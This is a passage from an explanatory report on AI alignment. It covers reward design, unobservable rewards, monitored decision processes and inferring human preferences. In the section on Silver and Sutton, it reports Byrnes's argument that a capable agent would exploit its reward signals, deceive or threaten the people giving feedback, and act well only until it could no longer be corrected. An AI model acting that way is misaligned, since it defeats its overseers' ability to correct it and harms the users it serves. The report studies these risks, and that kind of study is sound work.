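The right end has a utility of 1 in both models, and the other cells have 0, as expected. But this case is easy because the agent can see the right end, so a goal stated in terms of observations would have carried over just as well. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old cell 2, the new middle cell would have a utility of about 0.5. The agent learned from experience that the corridor has five cells, but it can't learn from experience that standing in the middle is half as good. That number comes from de Blanc's translation rule, and another rule might give a different number without making the agent's predictions any worse.

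The household robot could face the same question about "watered". Suppose its first model classes the soil as wet or dry, and a later model has separate figures for the surface and the roots. The two figures usually agree, but after a light sprinkle the surface is wet and the roots are dry. The robot can find out which figure better predicts whether the plant will wilt. That tells it which figure "watered" should refer to only if it also knows that the point of watering was to keep the plant alive, since an owner who likes the smell of damp soil might mean the surface.

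### What a value refers to

An agent that serves people has to translate their values, too. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that people mostly value things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. Someone who wants strangers to be happy wants them to actually be happy, even if that person never finds out whether they are. The difficulty Wentworth raises is that these things are variables in a person's model of the world, which may be wrong. If someone wants ghosts to actually be happy, it is unclear what an assistant that knows there are no ghosts should do.

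An assistant could try to avoid the question by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking which they prefer. In Wentworth's example, some of these worlds contain a genocide, but people notice it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. They rank the worlds with those reports low, so the assistant concludes that they want mass killings to stay out of the news. It has optimized their estimate of how good the world is, much as the robot optimized its moisture reading. Asking people to rank the assistant's actions directly would help only if they could predict the effects of those actions.

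The assistant also has to choose between the person's model, which may predict badly, and its own, which may have no variable for what the person cares about.

Some references are easier to establish than others. As Wentworth notes, anyone who examines one tree learns something about other trees, so an alien with very different concepts could still find the pattern useful. An agent can test this by checking how well facts about one tree predict facts about the next. If a human concept picks out a pattern that improves predictions in both models, that is good evidence that both models refer to the same thing. The ghosts fail this test. But a person who stops believing in ghosts might drop the value or start caring about the wishes people left when they died, and the test gives no reason to prefer either response.

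### The Era of Experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for rewards that an agent can measure. They predict that agents will surpass people by learning mainly from their own actions. They list dozens of possible reward signals, including profit, exam results, heart rate and energy consumption, and call them grounded because they come from the world. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, human feedback also counts as grounded if it concerns the consequences of an action, such as how a cake tastes.

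No single signal would suit every user, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that adapts to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would report how satisfied they were, and these reports would adjust the choice of signals. The agent would learn a great deal from easily collected measurements, and a small amount of human feedback would correct any mismatch between the signals and the goal. The Decoder reports that they also think constant interaction with the world could make agents safer, because agents could notice unintended consequences and adjust. Some things, such as medical trials, would still take time, which would slow reckless progress.

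Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a powerful agent would exploit any such reward. It could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise without end. Byrnes accepts that developers can currently handle this by watching the agent, switching it off and changing the reward. This would stop working once an agent could plan well enough to expect the correction, because it would behave well until nobody could stop it.

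The user's reports partly answer this objection. A user who finds the tracker on a paint shaker will presumably be dissatisfied, and the reward function can stop counting those steps. The user can contradict the tracker, just as the visitor in the hall could contradict the sensor in the shower. But the reports are signals too, and an agent could try to deceive or threaten the person who makes them. Silver and Sutton's plan therefore looks reasonable if the agent can influence only a few of its sources of feedback, but much less so if it can influence them all. Their essay gives no way to tell when an agent has gained that much influence.

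Byrnes does not think every learning agent would seek out its own delusion box. Such agents usually choose plans using a learned estimate of value, which can differ from the reward in situations they haven't experienced. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they expect to become addicted, although taking it would be highly rewarding. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. By analogy, an agent that had learned to value watered plants might refuse to move the probe. Or it might have learned to value something its designers never intended. By the time the reward corrected this, the agent might already have carried out a plan that nobody could undo.

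In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that the problem affects almost all reward functions in the literature, because they depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. In practice, a penalty for lying therefore penalises getting caught. Training the agent to fit its reward more closely would make it better at exploiting the reward's errors. Stopping the training early might prevent this, but could leave the agent with values that its designers hadn't finished shaping.

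Byrnes looks to the human brain for an alternative. If a brain produced a negative reward only when a large spider was in view, the person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would eventually learn that unseen spiders are harmless. Byrnes thinks people don't learn this because a learned predictor feeds into the reward itself, so believing a spider is nearby is unpleasant even with closed eyes. Byrnes has not yet fully worked out how to build such rewards into a machine. These rewards would have the same weakness as Hibbard's utility function, since a person who wrongly believes the spider has gone feels just as relieved as one who is right.

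## World states the agent does not observe

An agent that values the world and not just its sensor readings may care about things its sensors never report. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a toy world where every observation is the same. One hypothesis gives the first of two actions a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, and the other hypothesis reverses these rewards. The agent can experiment forever without doing permanent damage, but it can't learn which hypothesis is true because both predict the same observations.

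The agent could instead score each action by the reward it expects, which is 0.5 for either action if it thinks the hypotheses are equally likely. Kosoy shows that this substitution leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged, but it hides how much reward the agent loses through ignorance. An agent that knew the right hypothesis would earn 1 on every step, so the ignorant agent loses 0.5 per step for as long as it runs. With the substitute reward, even the informed agent would score 0.5, so the loss would appear to be zero.

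### Rewards that an experiment could estimate

Kosoy's solution is to give different rewards only to states that experiments could tell apart. For example, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to a malaria charity. She will probably never see the person her donation saves, but someone could measure whether people in Africa are alive and well. The reward in the toy world is more like the welfare of an invisible monster whose condition affects nothing else.

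In Kosoy's terms, an instrumental state consists of the probabilities of everything the agent might observe from now on, under each policy it could follow. As in a predictive state representation, hidden states that no test could tell apart count as the same state, so they have the same reward.

An *instrumental reward function* gives each instrumental state a number, and the number for a mixture of states must be the average of their numbers. Suppose a factory makes boxes with two buttons. Each button either lights a lamp or does nothing, and the box burns out after one press. In one shipment, half the boxes have two working buttons and the rest have none. In another, half the boxes have only a working left button and the rest have only a working right button. The lamp lights half the time, whichever button the agent presses and whichever shipment the box came from.

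An agent that valued boxes with matching buttons would give every box in the first shipment a 1 and every box in the second a 0, although no experiment on the boxes could tell the shipments apart. The averaging rule excludes this reward but allows a reward for the number of working buttons, which averages one per box in both shipments. The agent can estimate that number by pressing a button at random and recording 2 if the lamp lights and 0 if it doesn't. If only one button works, it will record 2 half the time, which gives the correct average of 1.

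The reward must also be continuous, which means that differences further in the future must matter less and less. Suppose a lamp may light up at some unknown time. A reward of 1 if the lamp ever lights fails this condition, because the agent could wait forever without learning whether it will. A reward that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 for each step before the lamp lights meets the condition. The agent can estimate this reward by waiting for the lamp, with a one in ten chance of giving up after each step, and recording 1 if it sees the lamp light and 0 if it gives up first.

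Kosoy proves that a reward function meets these conditions exactly when some experiment could estimate it. An experiment here is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, and a bounded score for what the agent saw along the way. For every instrumental reward function, some experiment has an expected score equal to the reward of the state the world was in when the experiment began. A single run may be far off, but the average over many runs from the same state would be right. The same experiment works in every environment, so the agent can use it before it knows what kind of world it is in, although the experiment may be slow or require many resources.

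### The shuttered box

The experiment may also destroy what the agent values. In Kosoy's example, an imaginary agent called Clippy wants paperclips. It uses levers to control mechanical arms inside a closed box, which also contains scrap metal and a few destructive mice. The sounds from the box give Clippy only a rough idea of what is happening. It can open a shutter to look inside, but the arms then move wildly and ruin whatever they have made, so Clippy has to leave most of its paperclips unseen in order to have them.

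Suppose Clippy knows two lever sequences. One makes a paperclip 80 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, but Clippy doesn't know which is which. It can run one sequence a day for 1,000 days. If it picks one at random and never looks, it can expect 550 paperclips. If it tries each sequence 20 times and looks every time, it ruins 40 days' work but will almost certainly identify the better sequence. Running that sequence for the remaining 960 days should make about 768 paperclips.

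Clippy will never see those 768 paperclips. The evidence for them is good because, on each test day, the paperclip was either there or not there before the shutter opened. The test days must also resemble the other days. If Clippy always tested on Mondays and the mice were quieter on Mondays, its estimate would be too high. Choosing the test days at random would avoid this.

The household robot has to water plants in a room without sensors. If it could only check whether a plant had had enough water by pulling it up and looking at the roots, it could sacrifice a few plants to test its routine and leave the rest in their pots.

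Some rewards can be estimated only by an agent that remembers the past. Suppose the resident points to one of two identical pots, says it holds a cutting from an old friend's garden, and asks the robot to look after that one. While the robot remembers which pot it was, it can check on the right plant. If the robot and the resident both forget, there may be no experiment that could tell them which pot it was. Kosoy calls such rewards semi-instrumental, and thinks the narrower class that excludes them is a better model of goal-directed behaviour. If a reward can depend on the whole history, any behaviour can be optimal. For example, driving in circles all day is optimal for a robot whose reward is for having driven in circles.

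Kosoy also proves a limit on how much an agent loses while it learns this kind of reward. The proof covers a simpler setting, in which the agent sees the full state but doesn't know how the reward depends on it. For example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight, and can see which are which, but doesn't know which metal is heavier. The algorithm alternates between acting on a randomly drawn plausible hypothesis and running the experiment that estimates the reward. The proof assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake.

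### Monitored decision processes

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a more practical case, a household robot whose owner is sometimes out. In its model, called a Mon-MDP, the environment produces a reward for each action the agent takes. A separate monitor, which has its own states and may respond to the agent's actions, determines whether the agent sees that reward or just a marker for "unobserved". The monitor may also impose a penalty. The agent aims to maximize the environment's total reward, seen and unseen, minus any penalties.

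If the robot spills water in an empty house, the spill still counts against it, even if the floor dries before the owner comes back.

An agent that treats unseen rewards as zero can mistake a worse option for a better one. Suppose an agent moves between three places. One round trip gives a reward of −10 on the way out and 2 on the way back, for a total of −8. Another gives −1 and 1, for a total of 0. If the agent observes its reward only on the step that gives 2, and records all other rewards as zero, the first trip appears to total 2 and the second 0, so the worse trip looks better.

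Parisi and colleagues compared several ways of handling unseen rewards on three small grids. The agent that treated them as zero walked over cells with a penalty of 10 and asked for monitoring only when it expected something good. An agent that learned only from the rewards it saw asked for monitoring on every step in the two grids where it could ask. The most successful agent kept a table of the average reward it had seen for each action in each place, used the table whenever the reward was hidden, and found the best policy on all three grids. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method works in any finite Mon-MDP where the agent can keep returning to every state, can sometimes see every reward, and never receives a false one.

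Real houses may not meet these conditions. To classify the possibilities, the paper calls two Mon-MDPs indistinguishable if the agent cannot test them against each other.

| Case | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | At least one policy is best in every Mon-MDP the agent can't distinguish from its own | The owner sometimes watches each chore |
| Unsolvable | No policy is best in all of them | Nobody ever reacts when the robot waters the balcony, which may or may not be welcome |
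| Hopeless (an extreme unsolvable case) | The agent can't rule out any set of environment rewards | Nobody ever gives the robot any feedback |

By this definition, a problem can be solvable even if the agent never learns some of its rewards. Suppose the robot has to cross the hall exactly once a day whatever it does, and never finds out whether this annoys the resident. The hidden reward is the same for every policy, so the robot can still work out the best one.

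In unsolvable cases, Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the best worst case, as the agent did when it took the gold bars and avoided the unknown path. But an agent can't be sure that a reward is unobservable, because it may just be hard to observe. Under the algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, the agent therefore spends some episodes trying to observe rewards it has never seen, and in others it assumes the worst about them. Each failed attempt lowers an upper bound on the chance of seeing the reward, but like the bound for a clean record, this bound never reaches zero.

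This algorithm learned the best worst-case policy even when switching on the monitor revealed a reward only 5 per cent of the time. It did better than the algorithm from *Beyond Optimism* in 43 of 48 test worlds and about as well in the other five. The paper also proves a limit on how many poor decisions the algorithm will make. That limit is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so it is fifty times higher if the chance is one in 1,000 than if it is one in 20.

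### Watering plants that nobody checks

A table of rewards treats every state separately, so an agent can't apply what it learns about one plant to another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling replaced the table with a neural network that could generalize. Their simulated robot moves around a ten-by-ten grid with eight plants, each fully dry, partly dry or wet. As in the earlier example, it earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses points for mistakes. At each step a plant has a 5 per cent chance of becoming drier, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The network that replaced the table, called the reward model, learns to predict rewards from the ones the robot sees. A second network uses those predictions to learn which actions are best.

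In the first experiment, the robot could see its reward on any step by taking a penalty of 0.2. There were more than 10²¹ possible states, too many to list in a table. The robot with the reward model came close to the best possible return and soon stopped checking its reward.

In the second experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room and had no way to ask for them in the right half. This makes the problem unsolvable under the definition above, since watering plants might be good on the left and bad on the right. The robot nevertheless watered the plants properly on both sides. The reward model's average squared error in the unmonitored half was 1.004 times that in the monitored half. A robot that treated unseen rewards as zero watered only the plants on the left and often spilled water on the floor.

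The researchers then put four ordinary plants in the left half, and four ordinary plants and four cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, which the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although its input represented them differently, with ordinary plants as 1, 1, 0 and cacti as 0, 1, 1.

The ratio of the errors rose to about two billion, but it is a poor measure of how bad the mistake was. If the robot expects to earn 1 for watering a cactus but loses 1, the squared error is 4. Dividing by a monitored error of 0.001 gives a ratio of 4,000, and dividing by 0.00001 gives 400,000, although the robot is equally wrong about cacti in both cases. The monitored error approaches zero as training continues, so the ratio keeps growing. The reported margin of error for the ratio is also thousands of times larger than the ratio itself.

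### Caution about unfamiliar plants

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions tended to be similar for familiar plants and to differ for unfamiliar ones. The robot repeatedly draws ten models and averages only the lowest few of their predictions. For example, if five of the ten models predict a reward of 1 for watering an unfamiliar plant and the other five predict −1, the average of all ten is 0, but the average of the lowest five is −1, so a robot that uses the lowest five leaves the plant alone. If all ten predict about 1 for a familiar plant, the robot still waters it.

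The test used a room where the monitored half contained ordinary plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also contained new types of plant. The table shows the average number of waterings per episode.

| Type of plant | One reward model | Lowest 5 of 10 | Lowest 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| New, coded 1, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
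| New, coded 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The robots hardly ever watered the other three new types. The type coded 1, 0, 0 is the exact opposite of a cactus, which may be why the single model rated it especially good to water. Its average of 4.0 is uncertain (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 8.0), but the cautious robots clearly watered this type less often.

Some of this improvement came from combining many models, because a robot that averaged all ten predictions also watered the new plants less than the robot with one model. Caution would have been a mistake if the new plants had been thirsty seedlings, because the cautious robots would have let them dry out. The researchers tried the method only with robots that had already learned, in the monitored half, that some plants shouldn't get water. Models trained only on ordinary plants might all have agreed to water the cacti, and a method that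 relies on disagreement would have given no warning.

### Success without a test

In the half-monitored room, the robot's predictions for the right side were accurate, but the robot had observed nothing that tested them. Suppose a second room were identical except that watering a dry plant on the right gives a reward of −1. The robot would see the same things, learn the same reward model and water the same plants, with bad results. The researchers knew which room the robot was in because they had written the reward rule. Only they could calculate the ratio of the errors, since it depends on rewards the robot never sees.

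Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute successful generalization to the way the robot represents what it sees, the network's ability to generalize, and the regularity of the reward. The designers control the first two, but the third is a fact about the world, and the robot has evidence of it only from the left half. The robot that watered cacti had similarly good evidence from the left half, so evidence from that half doesn't show whether a robot's predictions will hold on the other side.

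It is still reasonable to assume some regularity. "Dry plants need water" explains all the rewards on the left and is simpler than the same rule with an exception for the right. But simplicity helps less with cacti, because "water everything that grows" and "water everything that looks like this" are both simple and both fit the data.

A small change to the room would let the robot test its assumption. If it could carry one cactus to the left half and water it there, it would see the penalty and could avoid watering the other three. It would still have to assume that a cactus has the same needs on both sides of the room. The resident could check that second assumption by spending an afternoon in the right half.

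### Implied and additional invisibles

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky considers a photon that the expansion of the universe eventually carries out of its sender's reach. After that, no experiment by the sender can ever test the photon's state. He distinguishes two kinds of belief about such things. Belief in the *implied invisible* follows from laws that have passed tests elsewhere, as does the belief that the photon still exists. Belief in the *additional invisible* requires a further claim, such as that a monster ate the photon after it left. No evidence bears on the further claim, so its probability should stay at its prior value.

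The distinction relies on measuring simplicity by the length of the laws, not the number of things that obey them. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ possible laws that take 100 bits to write down, so it takes roughly 100 bits of evidence to single one out. Adding a billion galaxies that follow the same law doesn't lengthen it, but adding the clause "except that photons vanish when they are out of reach" does. If the clause takes 20 bits, the longer law starts out about a million times less probable than the shorter one, and the ratio never changes because both laws predict the same observations.

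One reader of the essay objected that conservation of energy is itself a generalization from cases people have examined. If photons did vanish out of reach, the law would be false, so we can't use it to prove that they don't. The objection is correct, so the case that the photon still exists rests on the preference for shorter laws. That preference has worked well where people could check the results later, but nobody can check it beyond the horizon. Still, the horizon is in a different place for each observer. Someone further along the photon's path could detect it after the sender no longer could, so a law that made it vanish at the sender's horizon would have to single out one observer.

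### Whether to care about what nobody can report

The colony ship raises the further question of whether an agent should care about such things. The case for caring has three premises:

1. Tested laws, together with what the agent knows about its action, imply that the action will affect people it can never observe.
2. An agent should act on what well-tested laws imply, even where it can't check the result.
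3. By the agent's standard, effects on those people are good or bad whether or not the agent observes them.

Therefore, the agent should take those effects into account when it decides whether to launch the ship.

No observation could support or undermine the third premise. An agent that cared only about its own future experiences could agree with Yudkowsky about all the physics and still think the colony was a waste of fuel. But few people have such values. Another reader of the essay imagined sealing a person in a box that tortures them for fifty years and then destroys all the evidence. Most people would object just as strongly even if they were certain nobody would ever find out.

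The same reader argued that we don't interact with our future selves either. Someone who makes lunch is acting for the well-fed person they will be in an hour, whom they can't observe. An egoist could reply that the well-fed person will remember making lunch, but nobody on Earth will remember meeting the colonists. The box is less extreme than the ship, because anyone could open it during the fifty years.

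Verificationists can reject the first premise. They hold that saying something exists means saying it could make a difference to our experience, so there will be no colonists beyond the horizon for anyone to care about. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky replies with the example of a claim that particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003. Nobody will ever be able to check this claim, but it seems false rather than meaningless. He proposes that a statement is about our universe if we can trace a path of causes and effects to the thing it describes. For example, we can trace a path from the sight of a shipyard back to the yard itself, then forward to the ship it built. We can't observe the ship's later voyage, but we have often observed that objects keep existing when they move away.

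A verificationist could answer that the cake claim is meaningful because a suitably placed observer could have tested it. But the colonists can observe their own colony, so by the same reasoning the claim that they exist is meaningful too. If only the sender's observations count, the passengers can apply the same rule to Earth and conclude that it will disappear behind them. Each group would then think the other was wrong to believe in its own existence.

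A more practical objection is that an agent that acts on unseen effects will never discover its mistakes. The robot that watered cacti shows how serious this can be. The agent can reduce the risk by testing similar cases within its reach. If 90 out of 100 similar ships founded colonies around nearby stars, 90 per cent is a sensible estimate of the chance that the ship sent to the distant supercluster will do the same. But the supercluster might differ from nearby space in some way that matters, and nobody who stayed behind would find out.

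Yudkowsky also admits that in theory his rule can fail when the stakes are enormous. In his example, if a person says the word "Niblick", invisible demons will torture an unimaginable number of victims somewhere nobody can check. This claim is an additional invisible with a tiny probability. But an agent that multiplies that probability by the number of victims might never say the word, and no experience would correct the agent.

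### What Kosoy's restriction leaves out

Under Kosoy's definition, "the colony exists" and "the ship vanished at the horizon" describe the same instrumental state for an agent on Earth, so they must have the same reward. The agent can still value things it could test, such as the condition of the ship at its last signal. It could also value launching ships of a type that would survive a long voyage, since it could estimate whether they would by sending one to a nearby star.

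An agent with that reward would often make the same decisions as one that cared about the colonists. But the agent that cared about the colonists might cancel the launch if it thought that ships fare worse in the distant supercluster than anywhere within reach. The other agent would consider only the testable survival rate.

Kosoy introduces the restriction because an agent can't learn to do well on a reward that no experiment gives it evidence about. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has a good reason to avoid such rewards. But this isn't a reason to think that people beyond the horizon matter less, and Kosoy doesn't claim it is.

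### After the agent's own end

An agent can affect events that happen after its own end, which it will not observe. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. The robot's goal seems to require doing so, but instrumental rewards have difficulty representing that goal because the theory assumes that the agent acts and observes forever.

One way to include death is to add a special observation that the agent receives at every step after it dies, and only then. All the ways of being dead then give the same observations, so they are one instrumental state with one reward. Suppose that blocking the bullets has a 90% chance of saving the person in one attack and a 10% chance in another. The robot is destroyed in both and gets the same reward afterwards, so it can't take into account how likely its sacrifice is to work.

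Kosoy considers three ways around this problem:

- The agent could model itself as a ghost that goes on watching the world but can't affect it. A robot connected to a security camera might imagine the video continuing after its shutdown. Different outcomes would then produce different observations, but Kosoy considers this too fragile to rely on.
- The designers could allow many dead states with the same observation but different rewards. The robot could then weigh the person's chances, but it would no longer have any guarantee of learning to act well.
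- An outside adviser could guide the agent through irreversible choices. The agent would still have to learn its rewards for states in which it is alive by safe experiments, but would rely on the adviser's judgment about what happens after its death.

Kosoy thinks one could probably prove that an agent with such an adviser learns to act well, but leaves the proof for future work. If the adviser would shut the agent down, the agent would help with the shutdown. Kosoy also speculates that people who die for others may be following similar advice from their society about a world they will not be in. This would explain sacrifices by individuals, but not a sacrifice by humanity as a whole, because humanity would have nobody left to advise it.

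Idealized agents such as AIXI raise the same problem in a different form. Some of their hypotheses assign the next observation probabilities that add up to less than 1. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent's history ends there. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that, for an agent that maximizes reward, this ending is equivalent to entering a death state where the reward is always 0.

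That zero strongly affects what the agent does. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes a world where a safe action earns 1 and a risky action earns 2 but has a one in two chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on. The first row of the table gives the paper's values, and the other two rows change the scoring.

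| How the agent scores its history | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, and nothing after the end | 1 | 0.67 |
| Original rewards, plus 0.5 if the history ends | 1 | 1.17 |
| Every reward reduced by 3, and nothing after the end | −2 | −0.33 |

In the second row, the agent prefers the risky action because it values something it leaves behind. In the third row, it prefers the risky action because death ends its negative rewards. If histories never ended, subtracting 3 from every reward would not change its choices. The agent can learn from experience how much each action earns, but no later observation can show whether 0 or 0.5 was the right score for its death.

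A utility function that scores finite histories can give different scores to different ways of ending. The robot bodyguard, for example, could score higher if it last saw its client running for the door. But the score depends only on what the robot saw before the end, so it amounts to a forecast of whether the client escaped. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also argues that the missing probability may just mean that a hypothesis has stopped making predictions, not that the agent may die. The agent would then be ignorant of what comes next and have no particular reason to expect its end.

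An agent also has trouble learning how likely it is to die. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death, given the actions it actually takes, falls toward zero the longer it survives, whatever the true chance is. If a million agents each have a 1 in 100 chance of dying at every step, about 43 will be alive after 1,000 steps, and those 43 will have observed only survival. An examiner who could also count the dead would reach a very different estimate. AIXI may still believe that actions it hasn't tried are deadly, which may keep it from trying them.

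The household robot would face a simple version of this problem if its makers planned to scrap it on Friday and the resident would be away for the two weeks after that. The robot could leave a drip bottle in each pot in the room without sensors. Before Friday, it can test a bottle on a living-room plant and measure how fast it empties, which gives it a reasonable forecast for the two weeks. But if the robot's reward stops when it is scrapped, it has no reason to fill the bottles.

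## Other minds

The household robot's fourth commitment is to cause the resident no distress. Its makers might mean that the resident won't complain, cry or walk out of the room, that the robot won't do anything the resident would prefer it not to do, or that the resident won't feel bad. The robot can meet one of these standards and fail another. A polite resident may hate the vacuum cleaner for years without complaining, and a resident who wants the robot to wake them for their medicine may still feel awful each time.

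Only the claim about what the resident will do and say directly predicts the robot's observations. The robot can forecast complaints with a general value function whose cumulant is 1 whenever its microphone picks one up, then compare the forecast with the evening's recording. Claims about what the resident prefers or feels concern hidden states, and the robot needs further assumptions to connect them with anything it hears.

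### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Even forecasts of behaviour become unreliable when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far an observer can predict an agent's choices in a situation the observer hasn't seen. The paper is about AI systems, but the argument applies to anyone who picks the action they expect to turn out best. The observer knows how well each action turned out in familiar conditions and assumes the agent knows this too.

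In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. At first, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. A second drug then gives everyone good blood pressure, and the observer wants to know which treatment the AI will now prefer.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had good blood pressure and did well | 20% | 40% |
| Patients who had poor blood pressure, so their result with the drug is unknown | 60% | 60% |
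| Possible success rate with the drug | 20–80% | 40–100% |

The system might believe that the drug will bring A's success rate to 80 per cent and B's to 40, or A's to 20 and B's to 80. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out an action only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other action. If 95 per cent of patients had had good blood pressure from the start, the range of possible success rates for each treatment would be only 5 points wide, and a modest difference between the treatments would be enough to rule one out.

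Observers can narrow the ranges by watching the system in several settings. But if the system learns only that something about its patients has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice it might make. Observers also can't tell from behaviour whether the system believes it is being fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

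A robot whose resident is about to start taking sleeping pills has the same difficulty. It can't be sure from what it observed last year how the resident will react to late vacuuming once on the pills, but it can find out by vacuuming late.

These results also assume that the observer can measure how well each outcome suits the agent. If the medical system aims at something other than the measured result, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the observer can't rule out any choice in the new setting. The robot often can't measure how well an outcome suits the resident. For example, it can't tell how much the resident wanted a door shut just from seeing them shut it.

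### The same behaviour from opposite preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It usually assumes that the agent is rational, perhaps with some random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness.

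Suppose the resident always shuts the study door when the robot vacuums the hall. At least three pairs fit:

| How the resident chooses | Reward for shutting the door | Reward for leaving it open |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Shuts the door whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

The first resident wants the door shut. The second wants it open but always acts against this wish, and the third doesn't care. If the robot starts shutting the door itself, it helps the first resident and harms the second.

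Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves every action unchanged, however complicated the behaviour is. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further watching can't help. The robot could jam the door open or offer the resident earplugs, but every pair of reward and planner would predict the same response to each action. The pairs are therefore not testable against each other by the definition used in this report.

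A post about this result, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares it with two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory to make predictions, and someone who only wants to predict the resident can likewise use any of the three pairs. But a robot trying to help has to choose among them, and if it picks the reversed pair, it will work to give the resident the opposite of what they want.

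### Why simplicity does not settle it

In the case of the photon beyond the cosmic horizon, a preference for shorter laws favoured one of two hypotheses that no experiment could separate. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same remedy here. They measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that the simplest pairs include useless ones. The argument has three steps:

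1. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, by running the planner on the reward. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. The pair "does all this whatever the rewards are, and every reward is zero" consists of that description and almost nothing else. It is therefore about as short as a pair can be.
3. A realistic pair has to contain more, because it also specifies which of the person's actions were mistakes and how bad they were.

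The first two steps are proofs, given a reasonable programming language. (One could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol, but only by already knowing the true pair.) The third is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic pair would have to include the size of this bias for each product and person. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Psychologists studying a well-known gambling puzzle found that people gave different answers about which choice was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A description of someone's errors therefore seems to contain information that isn't in their behaviour.

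The result about reversed pairs is a little weaker than it sounds. Reversing a pair takes only a few extra symbols, so the two pairs have similar lengths, but a difference of even ten bits would make the shorter one about a thousand times more probable. The shorter pair needn't be the correct one, though. "Choose the lowest cost" is as short as "choose the highest reward", so which pair is shorter may depend on arbitrary details of the programming language.

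### Assumptions that restore an answer

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, since they include a view of what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

Machine learning researchers commonly use Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 1 and a person chooses tea over coffee 88 per cent of the time, the reward for tea is higher by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Without the assumption, the same 88 per cent could come from someone who likes coffee better by 2 and tends to pick the worse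 option.

The assumption leads to wrong answers when mistakes are systematic. A resident who forgets their walking stick most mornings will appear to prefer walking without it. Newer methods still need assumptions. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of the values that matter in a setting and assumes that each agent weighs them in a simple sum. This makes the problem manageable, but if the resident cares about something that isn't on the list, the method will attribute their behaviour to something that is.

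Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that is almost certain to win. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but her calculation differs. Someone who could read that calculation might be able to tell which motive she had, if they knew what each part stood for. A brain has no labels like the variable names that offer a clue in a computer program.

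### People who are still learning what they like

Residents may not know their own preferences yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn by trial and error, seeing the person's actions but not the rewards.

In one version, the only assumption is that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward lost through bad choices falls to zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by copying the learner's last action, but it generally can't learn the rest of the learner's preferences. Suppose a robot serves tea to a resident who always drinks chamomile. That choice is optimal both if chamomile is worth 1 and the other teas nothing, and if all the teas are worth the same. The robot knows what to serve, but not whether the resident will mind when the chamomile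 runs out. For any method of guessing the rewards, there is some learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to time.

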